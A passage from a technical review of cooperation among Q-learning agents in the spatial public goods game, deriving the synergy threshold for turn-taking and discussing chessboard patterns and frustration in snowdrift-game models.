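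Zheng and colleagues observed this early phase in their model. Free-riders earned more at first, so players learned to free-ride and the cooperation level fell from about one half. As contributors became scarcer, their average payoff overtook that of free-riders, and the level settled above zero. It did not rebound in the run they show, where $r = 3.32$ is just above their model's threshold, so a rebound is not a general feature of Q-learning in this game.

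Li and colleagues use the time courses to interpret the two thresholds. The first depends on whether cooperation can recover after the initial decline has left mostly free-riders. The second depends on whether players can avoid that decline and keep up the cooperation present at the start.

### The imitation benchmark

For comparison, Li and colleagues also ran a population of imitators, in which cooperation appeared only near $\hat r = 0.96$. The first threshold for learners is 0.43 lower. Not all of this difference can be attributed to learning, because the benchmark is much less favorable to contributors than the usual imitation model, for which Perc and colleagues give a threshold of $r = 3.74$, or $\hat r = 0.748$.

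In the usual model, players add up their payoffs from five games, update one at a time and change strategy only by copying. In the benchmark, players count only the payoff from the game they initiate, all update at once, and adopt a random strategy 1% of the time (mutation). These conditions match those of the learners, who also use only the payoff from their own game and choose at random 1% of the time. But the same conditions can still harm one population more than the other.

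Most of the gap between the two imitation models comes from the number of games counted in a player's payoff. Zheng and colleagues found a threshold of $r = 4.59$, or $\hat r = 0.918$, when players updated one at a time with noise $K = 0.1$ and counted only the payoff from their own game. This noise is comparable to the $K = 0.5$ used for the usual threshold, where payoffs are added over five games. Counting one game instead of five therefore accounts for about 0.17 of the 0.21 difference in $\hat r$ between the usual threshold and the benchmark.

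Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, also found on several lattices that cooperation at a given $\hat r$ was generally lower when only a player's own game counted. They showed that this version of the game is equivalent to a set of two-player games. Each player plays one with every neighbour and one with itself, and a cooperator contributes a fifth of a unit in each game to provide a benefit of $r/5$. Imitators in the benchmark therefore compare payoffs that pairwise games could also produce, and they lose the advantage that groups of five have over pairs when all the groups count.

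The threshold rose further, from 4.59 to 4.80, when Zheng and colleagues updated all players at once (synchronous updating). The higher value corresponds to $\hat r = 0.96$, as in the benchmark of Li and colleagues. Whether synchronous updating helps or harms cooperation depends on the game. In the spatial models reviewed in *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), cooperation in one well-known game survived only with synchronous updating, while in other games the effect could go either way.

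Mutation also tends to make cooperation harder for imitators. *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* (2010) reports that, in a public goods game with punishment, higher mutation rates raised the synergy factor at which cooperation appeared. *Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules* (2019) found that mutation lowered cooperation in a two-player dilemma, especially in populations with many imitators, unless it was so frequent that behaviour became almost random. At a rate of 1%, however, mutation probably moves the threshold very little. Zheng and colleagues mention no mutation in their imitation model and still found a threshold of 0.96. Mutation may mainly keep a few contributors in the population at every value of $\hat r$.

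### How noise and the network change the benchmark

The benchmark's threshold also depends on the noise in copying. In *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026) studied imitators on random networks where everyone has four neighbours and each player's payoff comes only from their own game. They used equations that track how many players of each type have a given number of contributing neighbours, and checked the results against simulations with 100,000 players. Without noise, contributors survived above $r = 2.5$, and this threshold approached 5 as the noise grew.

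The value 2.5 follows from the payoffs. Without noise, a player copies whoever earned more, however small the difference. A contributor with $m$ contributing neighbours earns more than a free-rider with $m'$ contributing neighbours if

$$\frac{r}{5}\,(m + 1 - m') > 1.$$

Since $m$ and $m'$ are whole numbers, the outcome of a comparison can change only at $r = 5$, $5/2$, $5/3$ and so on. The cooperation level is constant between these values, and in the simulations it jumped at 2.5 and 5. When $r$ is below $5/3$, no contributor can outperform an adjacent free-rider, because the contributor has at most three contributing neighbours and the free-rider has at least one.

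On the square lattice with the same payoffs, however, Flores and colleagues found that contributors died out at all values of $\hat r$ below 1 when the noise was 0.001. Clusters of contributors could expand at their edges and corners once $\hat r$ exceeded 0.5, but free-riders invaded them more often than they expanded. Raising the noise to $K = 0.1$ lowers the threshold to 0.918. For imitators who count only their own game, the threshold can therefore be anywhere from $\hat r = 0.5$ to $\hat r = 1$, depending on the noise and the network. The learners' value of 0.534 is near the lower end of this range.

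### Learners with less information

Comparing two populations of learners helps to separate the effect of learning from the effect of what players know. Zheng and colleagues used the same learning parameters as Li and colleagues, and their players also learn only from the games they initiate. However, each of their players takes one action per round for all its games and has only three states, depending on whether contributors among its four neighbours outnumber, equal or are outnumbered by free-riders. The state does not include the player's own last action.

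These learners began to cooperate at $r = 3.29$, or $\hat r = 0.658$. The table lists this value with the others for the square lattice.

| How players update | Payoffs that count | $r$ at the first threshold | $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one player at a time | All five games | 3.74 | 0.748 |
| Imitation, one player at a time | Own game | 4.59 | 0.918 |
| Imitation, all players at once | Own game | 4.80 | 0.96 |
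| Q-learning, three states, one action for all games | Own game | 3.29 | 0.658 |
| Q-learning, ten states, separate actions | Own game | 2.67 | 0.534 |

When the payoff rule stays the same and all players update at once, replacing imitation with the simpler form of Q-learning lowers the threshold by 0.30. The more detailed states and the separate actions together lower it by another 0.12. No run in either paper changes just one of these two features, so their individual contributions are unknown.

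Cooperation may also fall less among learners than among imitators when only one game counts toward payoffs. At $r = 4.60$, just above the threshold for imitators, Zheng and colleagues saw contributors survive in shifting clusters that made up about 13% of the population. At $r = 3.32$, contributors among the learners were scattered evenly over the lattice and formed no visible clusters. A payoff rule that makes clusters harder to defend would therefore reduce cooperation among these learners only slightly.

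The difference between learners and imitators depends considerably on which imitation model is used for comparison. Between $\hat r = 0.803$ and $0.96$, the learners of Li and colleagues cooperate at a high level, while almost all imitators in the benchmark free-ride. In the usual imitation model, contributors survive throughout this range. The learners' first threshold is only 0.21 below that model's, which is half the difference between the learners' threshold and the benchmark's.

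## What sets the synergy factor at which cooperation first appears?

Below the first threshold, almost every contribution in the model of Li and colleagues comes from random exploration. At the usual exploration rate of 0.01, an initiator sees exactly one of its four participants contribute in about 2% of rounds. Li and colleagues calculate when responding to such a chance contribution benefits a player.

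### The choice after a single contribution

Suppose an initiator free-rides while one participant contributes by accident. The initiator is now in state 01. If it free-rides again and everyone else does too, the group falls back to state 00 and stays there until the next accident. If the initiator contributes instead, it does so alone and moves to state 10. The participant may then contribute in return while the initiator free-rides, which takes the initiator back to 01. From there the two can go on taking turns:

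| Round | Initiator | Participant | Initiator's new state | Initiator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Free-rides | Contributes by accident | 01 | $\hat r$ |
| 1 | Contributes | Free-rides | 10 | $\hat r - 1$ |
| 2 | Free-rides | Contributes | 01 | $\hat r$ |
| 3 | Contributes | Free-rides | 10 | $\hat r - 1$ |

Whenever the initiator is in 01, the participant is in 10, and the other way round. Both can therefore keep the alternation going with the same rule, which is to contribute in state 01 and free-ride in state 10. (The equations of Li and colleagues put the two digits in the opposite order, so their 10 is the state called 01 here.)

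### Behaviour on either side of the threshold

Li and colleagues chose these two modes, the 00 loop and the alternation between 10 and 01, after simulating 900 players just below the threshold, at $\hat r = 0.532$, and just above it, at $\hat r = 0.534$. They recorded how often initiators were in each state and how often they contributed when in it.

At 0.532, initiators were in state 00 nearly all the time, and they free-rode almost regardless of what had happened in the previous round. At 0.534, state 00 was still the most common, but 10 and 01 had become frequent too. If an initiator had free-ridden while one participant contributed, it now tended to contribute in the next round.

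These frequencies alone do not show that 10 and 01 follow each other. To check the order of events, Li and colleagues used a version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that normally measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. For each pair of states $s$ and $s'$ they calculated

$$\kappa(s,s') = \frac{f(s,s') - f(s)\,f(s')}{1 - f(s)\,f(s')},$$

where $f(s)$ is the fraction of rounds that initiators spend in $s$, and $f(s,s')$ is the fraction of consecutive pairs of rounds in which they go from $s$ to $s'$. If the next state did not depend on the present one, $f(s,s')$ would equal $f(s)f(s')$ and kappa would be zero. A positive $\kappa(s,s)$ means that initiators stay in $s$ more often than chance predicts. If $\kappa(s,s')$ and $\kappa(s',s)$ are both positive and about equal, initiators tend to go back and forth between the two states. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal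 mixture of conditional cooperators* (2025) applies the same matrix to a population that combines Q-learning with a fixed rule of conditional cooperation.

Kappa depends on how common the states are as well as on how closely they are linked. Suppose initiators spend 10% of rounds in 01 and 10% in 10. If 01 always led to 10, kappa would be $(0.1 - 0.01)/(1 - 0.01)$, or about 0.09. Kappa can therefore be small even when one rare state always leads to another.

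At $\hat r = 0.532$, no value exceeded a few ten-thousandths. An accident took the initiator from 00 to 01 or 10, and it soon returned to 00. At $\hat r = 0.534$, the largest values were around 0.2, and a positive pair linked 01 with 10. The alternation thus appears within a change of 0.002 in $\hat r$, at the same point as cooperation.

### Deriving the threshold

Let $X$ be the value of contributing in state 01 and $Y$ the value of free-riding in state 10. These are the two table entries that an alternating player uses. The alternation continues undisturbed for a round if none of the four participants picks the action that its table disfavours. Each does so with probability $\varepsilon/2$, so the probability of an undisturbed round is

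$$q = \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^4.$$

Li and colleagues keep only the undisturbed rounds and drop the payoffs and future values that follow from a disturbance. On average, the Q-learning update then changes the two entries as follows:

$$X \leftarrow (1-\alpha)X + \alpha q\,\bigl[(\hat r - 1) + \gamma Y\bigr],$$

$$Y \leftarrow (1-\alpha)Y + \alpha q\,\bigl[\hat r + \gamma X\bigr].$$

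Contributing alone earns $\hat r - 1$ and leads to state 10, where the player's next entry is $Y$. Free-riding on the other's contribution earns $\hat r$ and leads back to $X$.

The entries stop changing, on average, when each update returns the value it started from. The learning rate then cancels, which leaves

$$X = q\,\bigl[(\hat r - 1) + \gamma Y\bigr], \qquad Y = q\,\bigl[\hat r + \gamma X\bigr].$$

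Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$X = q(\hat r - 1) + \gamma q^2 \hat r + \gamma^2 q^2 X,$$

and therefore

$$X = \frac{q\,\bigl[(\hat r - 1) + \gamma q\,\hat r\bigr]}{1 - \gamma^2 q^2}.$$

The alternative in state 01 is to free-ride and return to 00. In this approximation the player earns nothing now and nothing in later rounds, so free-riding is worth 0. The denominator of $X$ is always positive, so contributing has the higher value when the bracket is positive. Setting the bracket to zero gives the threshold:

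$$\hat r_1^* = \frac{1}{1 + \gamma q}.$$

Li and colleagues reach the same formula. Their expression for $X$ appears to swap the payoffs $\hat r$ and $\hat r - 1$, and used as printed, it would put the threshold at 0.469 with their usual settings. Their earlier equations and final result do not contain this slip.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $q$ is 0.980 and the formula gives 0.531. Other settings give:

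| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Exploration rate $\varepsilon$ | $\hat r$ at the threshold | $r$ in groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.531 | 2.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.671 | 3.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.577 | 2.89 |
| 0 | Any | 1 | 5 |
| Close to 1 | Close to 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The last row gives the lowest threshold the formula allows. Below $\hat r = 0.5$, two rounds of alternation yield $\hat r + (\hat r - 1)$, which is negative, so even a perfectly patient player loses by taking turns.

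### Why the next round matters

The threshold condition is easier to interpret when it is written as

$$1 - \hat r < \gamma q\,\hat r.$$

The left side is the player's net loss from contributing in the present round. The right side is the player's share of the other player's contribution in the next round, reduced by the discount factor and the chance of a disturbance. At $\hat r = 0.6$, the loss is 0.4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next round's share of 0.6 is worth $0.9 \times 0.98 \times 0.6 = 0.53$, so the player does better by contributing. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the share is worth only 0.29, and the player does better by free-riding. A player with $\gamma = 0$ ignores the next round and contributes only when $\hat r$ exceeds 1.

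The same condition appears in a two-player game. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Q-learners that can pay a cost $c$ to give their partner a benefit $b$. They found that a learner whose partner plays tit-for-tat, copying the learner's last move, comes to always cooperate if $\gamma > c/b$ and to always defect otherwise. In the public goods game, a lone contribution costs the contributor $c = 1 - \hat r$ and gives each other member $b = \hat r$, so the condition becomes $\hat r > 1/(1+\gamma)$, which is Li and colleagues' formula without exploration.

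In the calculation of Geng and colleagues, however, the patient learner contributes in every round with a tit-for-tat partner instead of taking turns, because two players who both contribute earn $2\hat r - 1$ each per round, twice what they average by alternating. In some other games, alternation is the best arrangement. *How individuals learn to take turns* reports simulations of two cases of the prisoner's dilemma, in both of which the payoff was 0 for mutual cooperation and −300 for being exploited. When the payoff for exploiting the other player was 500, taking turns averaged 100 per round and the learners came to alternate. When it was 100, taking turns averaged −100 and they cooperated simultaneously.

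Turn-taking in the public goods game is therefore probably a first step away from free-riding, not the best that two players can do. It needs only one accidental contribution to start, whereas simultaneous cooperation needs two players to contribute in the same round. Adding continued contribution as a third option against a tit-for-tat partner does not change the threshold, because without exploration all three options have the same value at $\hat r = 1/(1+\gamma)$.

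### Tests with other discount factors and exploration rates

Li and colleagues tested the formula by varying $\gamma$ with $\varepsilon$ fixed at 0.01, then $\varepsilon$ with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.9. The thresholds they found were consistent with the formula in both cases, even though it has no adjustable constant that could be fitted to them. Their close-up plots cover thresholds from 0.5 to 0.7 when $\gamma$ varies and from 0.52 to 0.56 when $\varepsilon$ varies. By the formula, these ranges correspond to discount factors above about 0.44 and exploration rates below about 0.07, so the table's values for $\gamma = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ seem to lie outside the tested range.

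The test with $\gamma$ is the more informative of the two, because low exploration can also help cooperation without any turn-taking. Geng and colleagues found this for learners without memory in a one-shot game. If such learners start with high enough expectations and $\varepsilon$ is below $1 - \sqrt{c/b}$, they cooperate most of the time because they explore too little to find out that defection gives a higher payoff. This condition does not depend on the discount factor, so a threshold that shifts with $\gamma$ as the formula predicts suggests that players respond to what they expect in the next round.

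Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, also found that more exploration makes patience more important. Their two players remember both actions of the previous round in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and never stop exploring, so they keep moving between cooperative and uncooperative strategies. Meylahn and Schäfer derived the discount factor above which the players should use cooperative strategies more than half the time, and it rises with $\varepsilon$. When they used this boundary to predict which kind of strategy dominated in simulations, the predictions scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5.

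### How far the approximations hold

At the usual settings, the formula slightly underestimates the threshold. It gives 0.5313, so turn-taking should already outperform free-riding at 0.532, but the simulated population still free-rode at that value. The error is at most 0.003, which is smaller than expected given the terms the derivation omits.

The derivation assigns a value of 0 to free-riding among free-riders, but accidental contributions by four participants bring in $4 \times 0.005 \times \hat r$, or about 0.011 per round, which adds up to 0.106 with $\gamma = 0.9$. Correcting only the value of free-riding would raise the threshold from 0.531 to 0.544. An alternating player also profits from accidents, so much of the correction should cancel, and the close agreement partly depends on this cancellation. The omitted terms are also of the same order in $\varepsilon$ as the effect of $q$,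 so the derivation does not guarantee the predicted influence of exploration. The simulations with different $\varepsilon$ are better evidence for that influence.

A more serious simplification is that the derivation assumes one participant will contribute in return and the other three will free-ride. After a lone contribution, all four of the others are in state 01. If all of them had learned to contribute in that state, four members would contribute in the next round, and the alternation between 10 and 01 would end at once. Two players can therefore take turns only if the other three free-ride in the same state in which the responder contributes. This requires players' tables to differ, at least for a time, and the derivation does not explain how they come to differ.

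The simulations also show more cooperation than turn-taking by two players can produce. A group that alternates between 10 and 01 has exactly one contributor in every round, so its cooperation level is 0.2. At $\hat r = 0.54$, just past the threshold, Li and colleagues found average levels between about 0.26 and 0.34 across the lattice, so two or more members must often contribute together. Comparing the two modes predicts the synergy factor at which free-riding stops being the better response, but not the level of cooperation above that point.

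Theories that treat neighbours as independent have a similar weakness in a related model. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, studied a prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice and calculated how often players were in each state, assuming that neighbours acted independently. Although the calculation used players' preferences taken from the simulations, its results matched the simulations perfectly when each player had one neighbour but deviated most when each had two to four.

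Their model also shows that players may fail to cooperate even where reciprocity would benefit them. In their main simulations, cooperation costs 0.1 and gives a benefit of 1.1, so the condition $\gamma > c/b$ is met once the discount factor exceeds about 0.09. Yet cooperation was negligible for every neighbourhood size when $\gamma$ was 0.7 or less. Their players have to take the same action towards all neighbours, and their states do not include their own last action, which makes it harder to reciprocate contributions. The three-state learners described earlier have similar restrictions, and they began to cooperate at $\hat r = 0.658$ with the same $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ for which the formula gives 0.531. The formula should therefore be used only for the ten-state model with separate actions, not for Q-learning in general.

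### The missing learning rate

The learning rate $\alpha$ cancels from the derivation because it changes how fast the entries approach their final values but not the average of those values. But individual entries keep fluctuating, and they fluctuate more when $\alpha$ is larger. Near the threshold, the values of contributing and free-riding are almost equal, so a fluctuation can easily reverse their order. Li and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 0.1 while they varied the other two parameters, so those runs do not test whether the threshold is independent of $\alpha$.

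In other models, the learning rate $\alpha$ affects how much players cooperate. A phase diagram in Zheng and colleagues' 2026 review shows that two learners in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate most when $\alpha$ is small and $\gamma$ is large. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), where players also have reputations, raising $\alpha$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ turned a highly cooperative population into one of defectors. Ku and colleagues found that a larger $\alpha$ reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods but increased it in large ones, where players meet many states too rarely to learn about them at a low learning rate. These results make it risky to apply the formula at learning rates far from 0.1, although none of them shows that the first threshold in the public goods game would move.

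Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary does not contain $\alpha$ either, and they examined when it can safely be left out. They started runs from ten different sets of tables and checked whether all the runs spent the same share of time in each strategy after 200 million rounds. When learning and exploration were both slow, the shares differed, so the starting tables still influenced the outcome. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and their larger discount factors, even $\varepsilon = 0.1$ was close to the point where this happened. Li and colleagues explore ten times less often, and although their runs are at least 50 times longer, a group of five has more states to learn than a pair. A population that starts with different tables might therefore begin to cooperate at a different $\hat r$.

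### Why the second threshold needs another calculation

The first threshold is easier to calculate than the second because the population just below it is simple. Nearly everyone is in state 00, free-riding is worth almost nothing, and one accidental contribution leads to a choice between two actions. Near the second threshold, at $\hat r = 0.803$, players already contribute most of the time and groups often have several contributors. Players pass through many of the ten states, so many cycles are possible and it is not obvious which two to compare. Neighbours also contribute at different rates, so a calculation would need at least two kinds of table, each depending on how players with the other kind behave.

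Comparing the stability of whole strategies, as Meylahn and Schäfer do, might be more suitable there. They ask how large an error in the table entries would make a player change its behaviour, and compare this margin for mutual defection with that for a strategy that restores cooperation after both players have defected. If only two members of a group ever contributed, their formula would require $\hat r$ to exceed about 0.77 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. This is close to 0.803, but may be a coincidence, because the formula describes pairs and they tested it only for discount factors up to 0.85 and exploration rates of at least 0.1.

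## What is the chessboard pattern and what keeps it in place?

In the model of Li and colleagues, players who contribute often and players who contribute rarely can settle into a regular arrangement. When Li and colleagues averaged each player's choices over a long part of a run, high and low contribution rates alternated from site to site, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. How clearly they alternated depended on $\hat r$:

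| $\hat r$ | Regime | Pattern in the long-run averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | No cooperation | None |
| 0.54 | Moderate, just above the first threshold | Blurred patches |
| 0.72 | Moderate | One clear board over the whole lattice |
| 0.84 | High, just above the second threshold | Blurred patches |
| 1.00 | High, where the dilemma ends | Almost none |

The pattern affects total cooperation too, helping it at the first transition and hindering it at the second.

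### A pattern that appears only in averages

The chessboard pattern is not visible in a single round. At $\hat r = 0.54$, average cooperation levels differ by at most about 0.08 across the lattice. In a single round, the cooperation level in a group of five can only be a multiple of 0.2, and chance alone makes it vary by about 0.2 around its average. If rounds were independent, averaging over 10,000 of them would reduce this variation to about 0.002. But learners' choices depend on earlier rounds, so reaching the same precision takes more rounds.

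Turn-taking alone would make neighbours' average contributions equal. Two neighbours who alternate perfectly behave differently in every round, but each contributes half the time. The chessboard therefore requires a lasting difference between neighbours, whether or not they also alternate from round to round.

Because the chessboard pattern is invisible in snapshots, other models of learners may contain one that nobody has noticed. Zheng and colleagues, for example, found no clusters of contributors in snapshots of their three-state learners, but a chessboard could still have been present.

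### Why frequent contributors have uncooperative groups

A player's own contribution rate is high where the cooperation level of its group is low. This follows from the geometry. On a chessboard, all four neighbours of a frequent contributor are infrequent ones. If the two kinds of player contribute at rates $h$ and $l$ in all their groups, the groups centred on them have cooperation levels of

$$\frac{h + 4l}{5} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{l + 4h}{5}.$$

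If, for illustration, the rates are $h = 0.8$ and $l = 0.2$, the frequent contributor's group has a level of 0.32 and the infrequent contributor's group 0.68. A map of group levels therefore shows the same chessboard as a map of individual rates, but with the colours swapped and three fifths of the contrast.

The frequent contributor also earns much less from the game it initiates. At $\hat r = 0.72$, these rates give it an average payoff of $0.72 \times 1.6 - 0.8 = 0.35$, compared with $0.72 \times 3.4 - 0.2 = 2.25$ for its neighbour. Imitators would tend to copy the neighbour, and the chessboard pattern would disappear, but the difference does not directly affect Q-learners.

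But it is less obvious why frequent contributors do not learn from their own experience to free-ride. At $\hat r = 0.72$, each contribution lowers a player's payoff in that round by 0.28, however many others contribute, and the payoff of a single round does not reward a player for doing the opposite of its neighbours. Frequent contributors must therefore be kept contributing by how their neighbours respond in later rounds.

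The relevant neighbours are the four next to the player on the grid, because a player learns only from the game it initiates. Those four all sit on squares of the opposite colour, although eight of the player's twelve co-players across its five games sit on its own colour.

### How neighbouring groups change over time

To see how stable the pattern is, Li and colleagues averaged the cooperation levels of neighbouring groups over a sliding window of time and calculated the correlation between them:

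| $\hat r$ | Window of $10^4$ steps | $10^5$ steps | $10^6$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.136 | −0.421 | −0.838 |
| 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.312 | 0.253 |
| 0.84 | 0.631 | 0.705 | 0.569 |

These numbers make sense only as correlations between changes over time. Neighbouring groups on a clear chessboard have opposite average levels, so correlating those levels across sites would give a strongly negative value at $\hat r = 0.72$. The correlation over time can be positive because two groups can rise and fall together while keeping different averages. Some positive correlation is expected, since neighbouring groups share two members, each of whom uses the same table in both groups.

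The signs suggest that the board becomes unstable for different reasons at the two ends of its range. At 0.60, one group gains cooperation while its neighbour loses it. If this continues long enough, high and low sites change places, and a long average blurs the two arrangements together. The exchange seems slow, because it is clearest in the longest window, which averages out more of the short-term variation. The value of −0.838 is the least certain of the three, because a run contains fewer independent windows of a million steps than of ten thousand.

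At 0.84, neighbouring groups gain and lose cooperation together. When both rise, the difference between them shrinks if the less cooperative group has more room to improve. At 0.72, the correlation between neighbouring groups is weak for every window, so they neither swap roles nor rise and fall closely together, and the chessboard pattern stays in place.

### The snowdrift game

Chessboards are easier to explain in the snowdrift game. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each can cooperate by shoveling or defect by staying in the car. If both shovel, each earns 1. If only one does, that driver earns $1 - b$ and the other earns $1 + b$. If neither does, both earn nothing. Because $b$ lies between 0 and 1, each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does.

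In *Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that patterns in which neighbours on a lattice behave in opposite ways are surprisingly rare in models based on imitation. A player who copies a neighbour becomes the same as that neighbour, which works against a chessboard. Ding and colleagues therefore used Q-learning, with 10,000 players who each remember their own last action and how many of their neighbours cooperated. Each player takes one action towards all its neighbours and receives the average payoff.

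In this model, unlike in the public goods game, chessboards appeared in single snapshots. They formed regions called domains, in which every player did the opposite of its neighbours. The colours in one domain can be the reverse of those in another, and where two such domains meet, a wall of mismatched players separates them.

Domains also explain the shape of the cooperation curve. Cooperation fell as $b$ rose, but the curve was almost flat in some stretches, where changing $b$ moved the walls but left the inside of the domains unchanged. These stretches became narrower and less steady as the learning rate increased.

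### Frustration

The number of flat stretches depended on the lattice. On the square lattice, where everyone has four neighbours, the domains had equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. On a triangular lattice, where everyone has six, there were two kinds of domain, with cooperator-to-defector ratios of 2:1 and 1:2. On a square lattice where diagonal neighbours also count, giving everyone eight, there were three kinds, with ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3.

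The extra kinds come from frustration. In a triangle of three neighbours, two can be opposite, but the third must match one of them. Of the eight ways to assign cooperation and defection to the three, six leave exactly one matching pair. Which of the six is better depends on the payoffs. In the model of Ding and colleagues, the frustrated players cooperated when $b$ was small and defected when it was large.

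The same problem, called frustration, occurs in magnets. According to *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015), Wannier first described it for atoms on a triangular lattice whose magnetic moments tend to point opposite to those of their neighbours. Any closed loop with an odd number of players causes it. A square lattice whose opposite edges are joined can therefore hold a perfect chessboard only if every row and column has an even number of players. In a row of four, high and low rates can alternate all the way round, but in a row of five the last player has the same rate as the first, who is its neighbour.

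In *Role-separating ordering in social dilemmas controlled by topological frustration*, Amaral, Perc and colleagues (2017) gradually removed the diagonal links from a triangular lattice until it became square. The level of cooperation in the snowdrift game changed with the amount of frustration, and they propose using it to measure frustration in other networks. On the full triangular lattice, players formed honeycomb-like patterns, which reduced the harm from frustration.

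Social networks usually contain loops of odd length, which make a perfect chessboard impossible, but neighbours can still mostly play opposite strategies. In *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas* (2019), where the payoffs changed periodically, links between distant players did not prevent this alternating order. It formed quickly because players only had to coordinate with those nearby, whereas universal cooperation required coordination across the whole population. Ding and colleagues found flat stretches on random networks where everyone had four neighbours, but only when the learning rate was low. On the square lattice, they survived at higher learning rates.

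### When one accident destroys a chessboard

Players who explore sometimes take the wrong action for their place in the pattern. Ding and colleagues worked out when the pattern can recover from such an error.

Suppose a player has $z$ neighbours, of whom $k$ cooperate. Its average payoff per neighbour is

$$u_C(k) = 1 - b\,\frac{z-k}{z}, \qquad u_D(k) = (1+b)\,\frac{k}{z},$$

if it cooperates and if it defects. Now take a defector in a settled pattern with $n$ cooperating neighbours. Since it earns $u_D(n)$ in every round, the value of defecting is

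$$Q = u_D(n) + \gamma Q.$$

One cooperating neighbour then defects by accident, and the player earns only $u_D(n-1)$. Ding and colleagues assume that everyone returns to their usual actions in the next round, so the future is still worth $Q$. The Q-learning update gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q + \alpha\,\bigl[u_D(n-1) + \gamma Q\bigr] = (1-\alpha)\,u_D(n) + \alpha\,u_D(n-1) + \gamma Q.$$

The alternative is to cooperate once and then return to defecting, which is worth $u_C(n) + \gamma Q$. The term $\gamma Q$ appears in both values and cancels, so the defector keeps its role if

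$$(1-\alpha)\,u_D(n) + \alpha\,u_D(n-1) \ge u_C(n).$$

A cooperator with $m$ cooperating neighbours can see a defecting neighbour cooperate by accident. By the same argument, it keeps cooperating if

$$(1-\alpha)\,u_C(m) + \alpha\,u_C(m+1) \ge u_D(m).$$

Inserting the payoffs and solving for $b$ gives the condition for a stable pattern:

$$\frac{z-n+\alpha}{z-\alpha} \;\le\; b \;\le\; \frac{z-m}{z-\alpha}.$$

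On the square lattice with $b = 0.1$, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 1.1, while cooperating would earn 1. When one neighbour defects by accident, the defector's payoff drops to 0.825. If the learning rate is $\alpha = 0.1$, the payoff side of the first condition drops to 1.0725, which is still above 1, so the player goes on defecting. If $\alpha = 0.5$, it drops to 0.9625 and the player switches to cooperation. Its neighbours then face a cooperator instead of a defector, and the disturbance can spread.

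The formula gives these ranges for domains on two of the lattices:

| Lattice and ratio of cooperators to defectors | $m$ | $n$ | Stable range of $b$ at $\alpha = 0.1$ | At $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 1:1 | 0 | 4 | 0.03 to 1 | 0.14 to 1 |
| Triangular, 2:1 | 3 | 6 | 0.02 to 0.51 | 0.09 to 0.55 |
| Triangular, 1:2 | 0 | 3 | 0.53 to 1 | 0.64 to 1 |

On the triangular lattice, neither kind of domain is fully stable in the gap between the two ranges. In simulations inside this gap, at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $b = 0.52$, both kinds appeared side by side with disordered regions between them. When Ding and colleagues varied $b$ and $\alpha$ with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.5, the predicted boundaries also broadly matched the simulations on all three lattices.

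The upper limit is less convincing than the lower one. When a neighbour cooperates by accident, a cooperator earns more and so becomes more willing to keep cooperating. The formula therefore allows values of $b$ slightly above $(z-m)/z$, where an undisturbed cooperator would already earn more by defecting.

Stability also does not guarantee that a pattern forms, because small domains must first appear by chance and then grow. Normally, the number of domains rose and then fell as they merged, while their average size kept increasing. With a high learning rate on lattices containing triangles, domains failed to grow even where the formula predicted stability. When both $\gamma$ and $b$ were large, disordered regions survived on all three lattices. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that everyone recovers in one step, which treats players as short-sighted.

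### Why this theory does not explain the public goods board

The same argument gives a very different result for the public goods game. Putting the payoffs of the game a player initiates into the two conditions shows that a contributor keeps its role after an accident only if

$$\hat r \ge \frac{1}{1+\alpha},$$

while a free-rider keeps its role only if $\hat r$ is at or below the same value. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this value is 0.909. Contributors and free-riders could therefore both be stable only at a single point, and certainly not at 0.72, where Li and colleagues found the clearest board.

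The one-step argument fails here because it leaves out how neighbours respond. In the snowdrift game, immediate payoffs are enough to make opposite roles stable, and the discount factor cancels from the condition. The learning rate cancels from the turn-taking calculation for the first threshold. A theory of the chessboard pattern in the public goods game would probably need both the discount factor and the learning rate, because players must value later responses and also keep their roles when accidents disturb their tables.

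### A chessboard from memory

Players in the snowdrift game can form a chessboard without Q-learning. In *Memory-Based Snowdrift Game on Networks* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2006), each player works out after every round which action would have earned more against its neighbours' actions. It remembers the last $M$ answers and cooperates in the next round with a probability equal to the share of those answers that were "cooperate".

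With $m$ cooperating neighbours out of $z$, cooperating earns more than defecting if $b$ is below $(z-m)/z$. On the square lattice, the best action changes at $b = 0.25$, 0.5 and 0.75. The cooperation curve dropped sharply at exactly these values and was flat between them. Ding and colleagues' upper limit approaches $(z-m)/z$ when the learning rate is close to zero.

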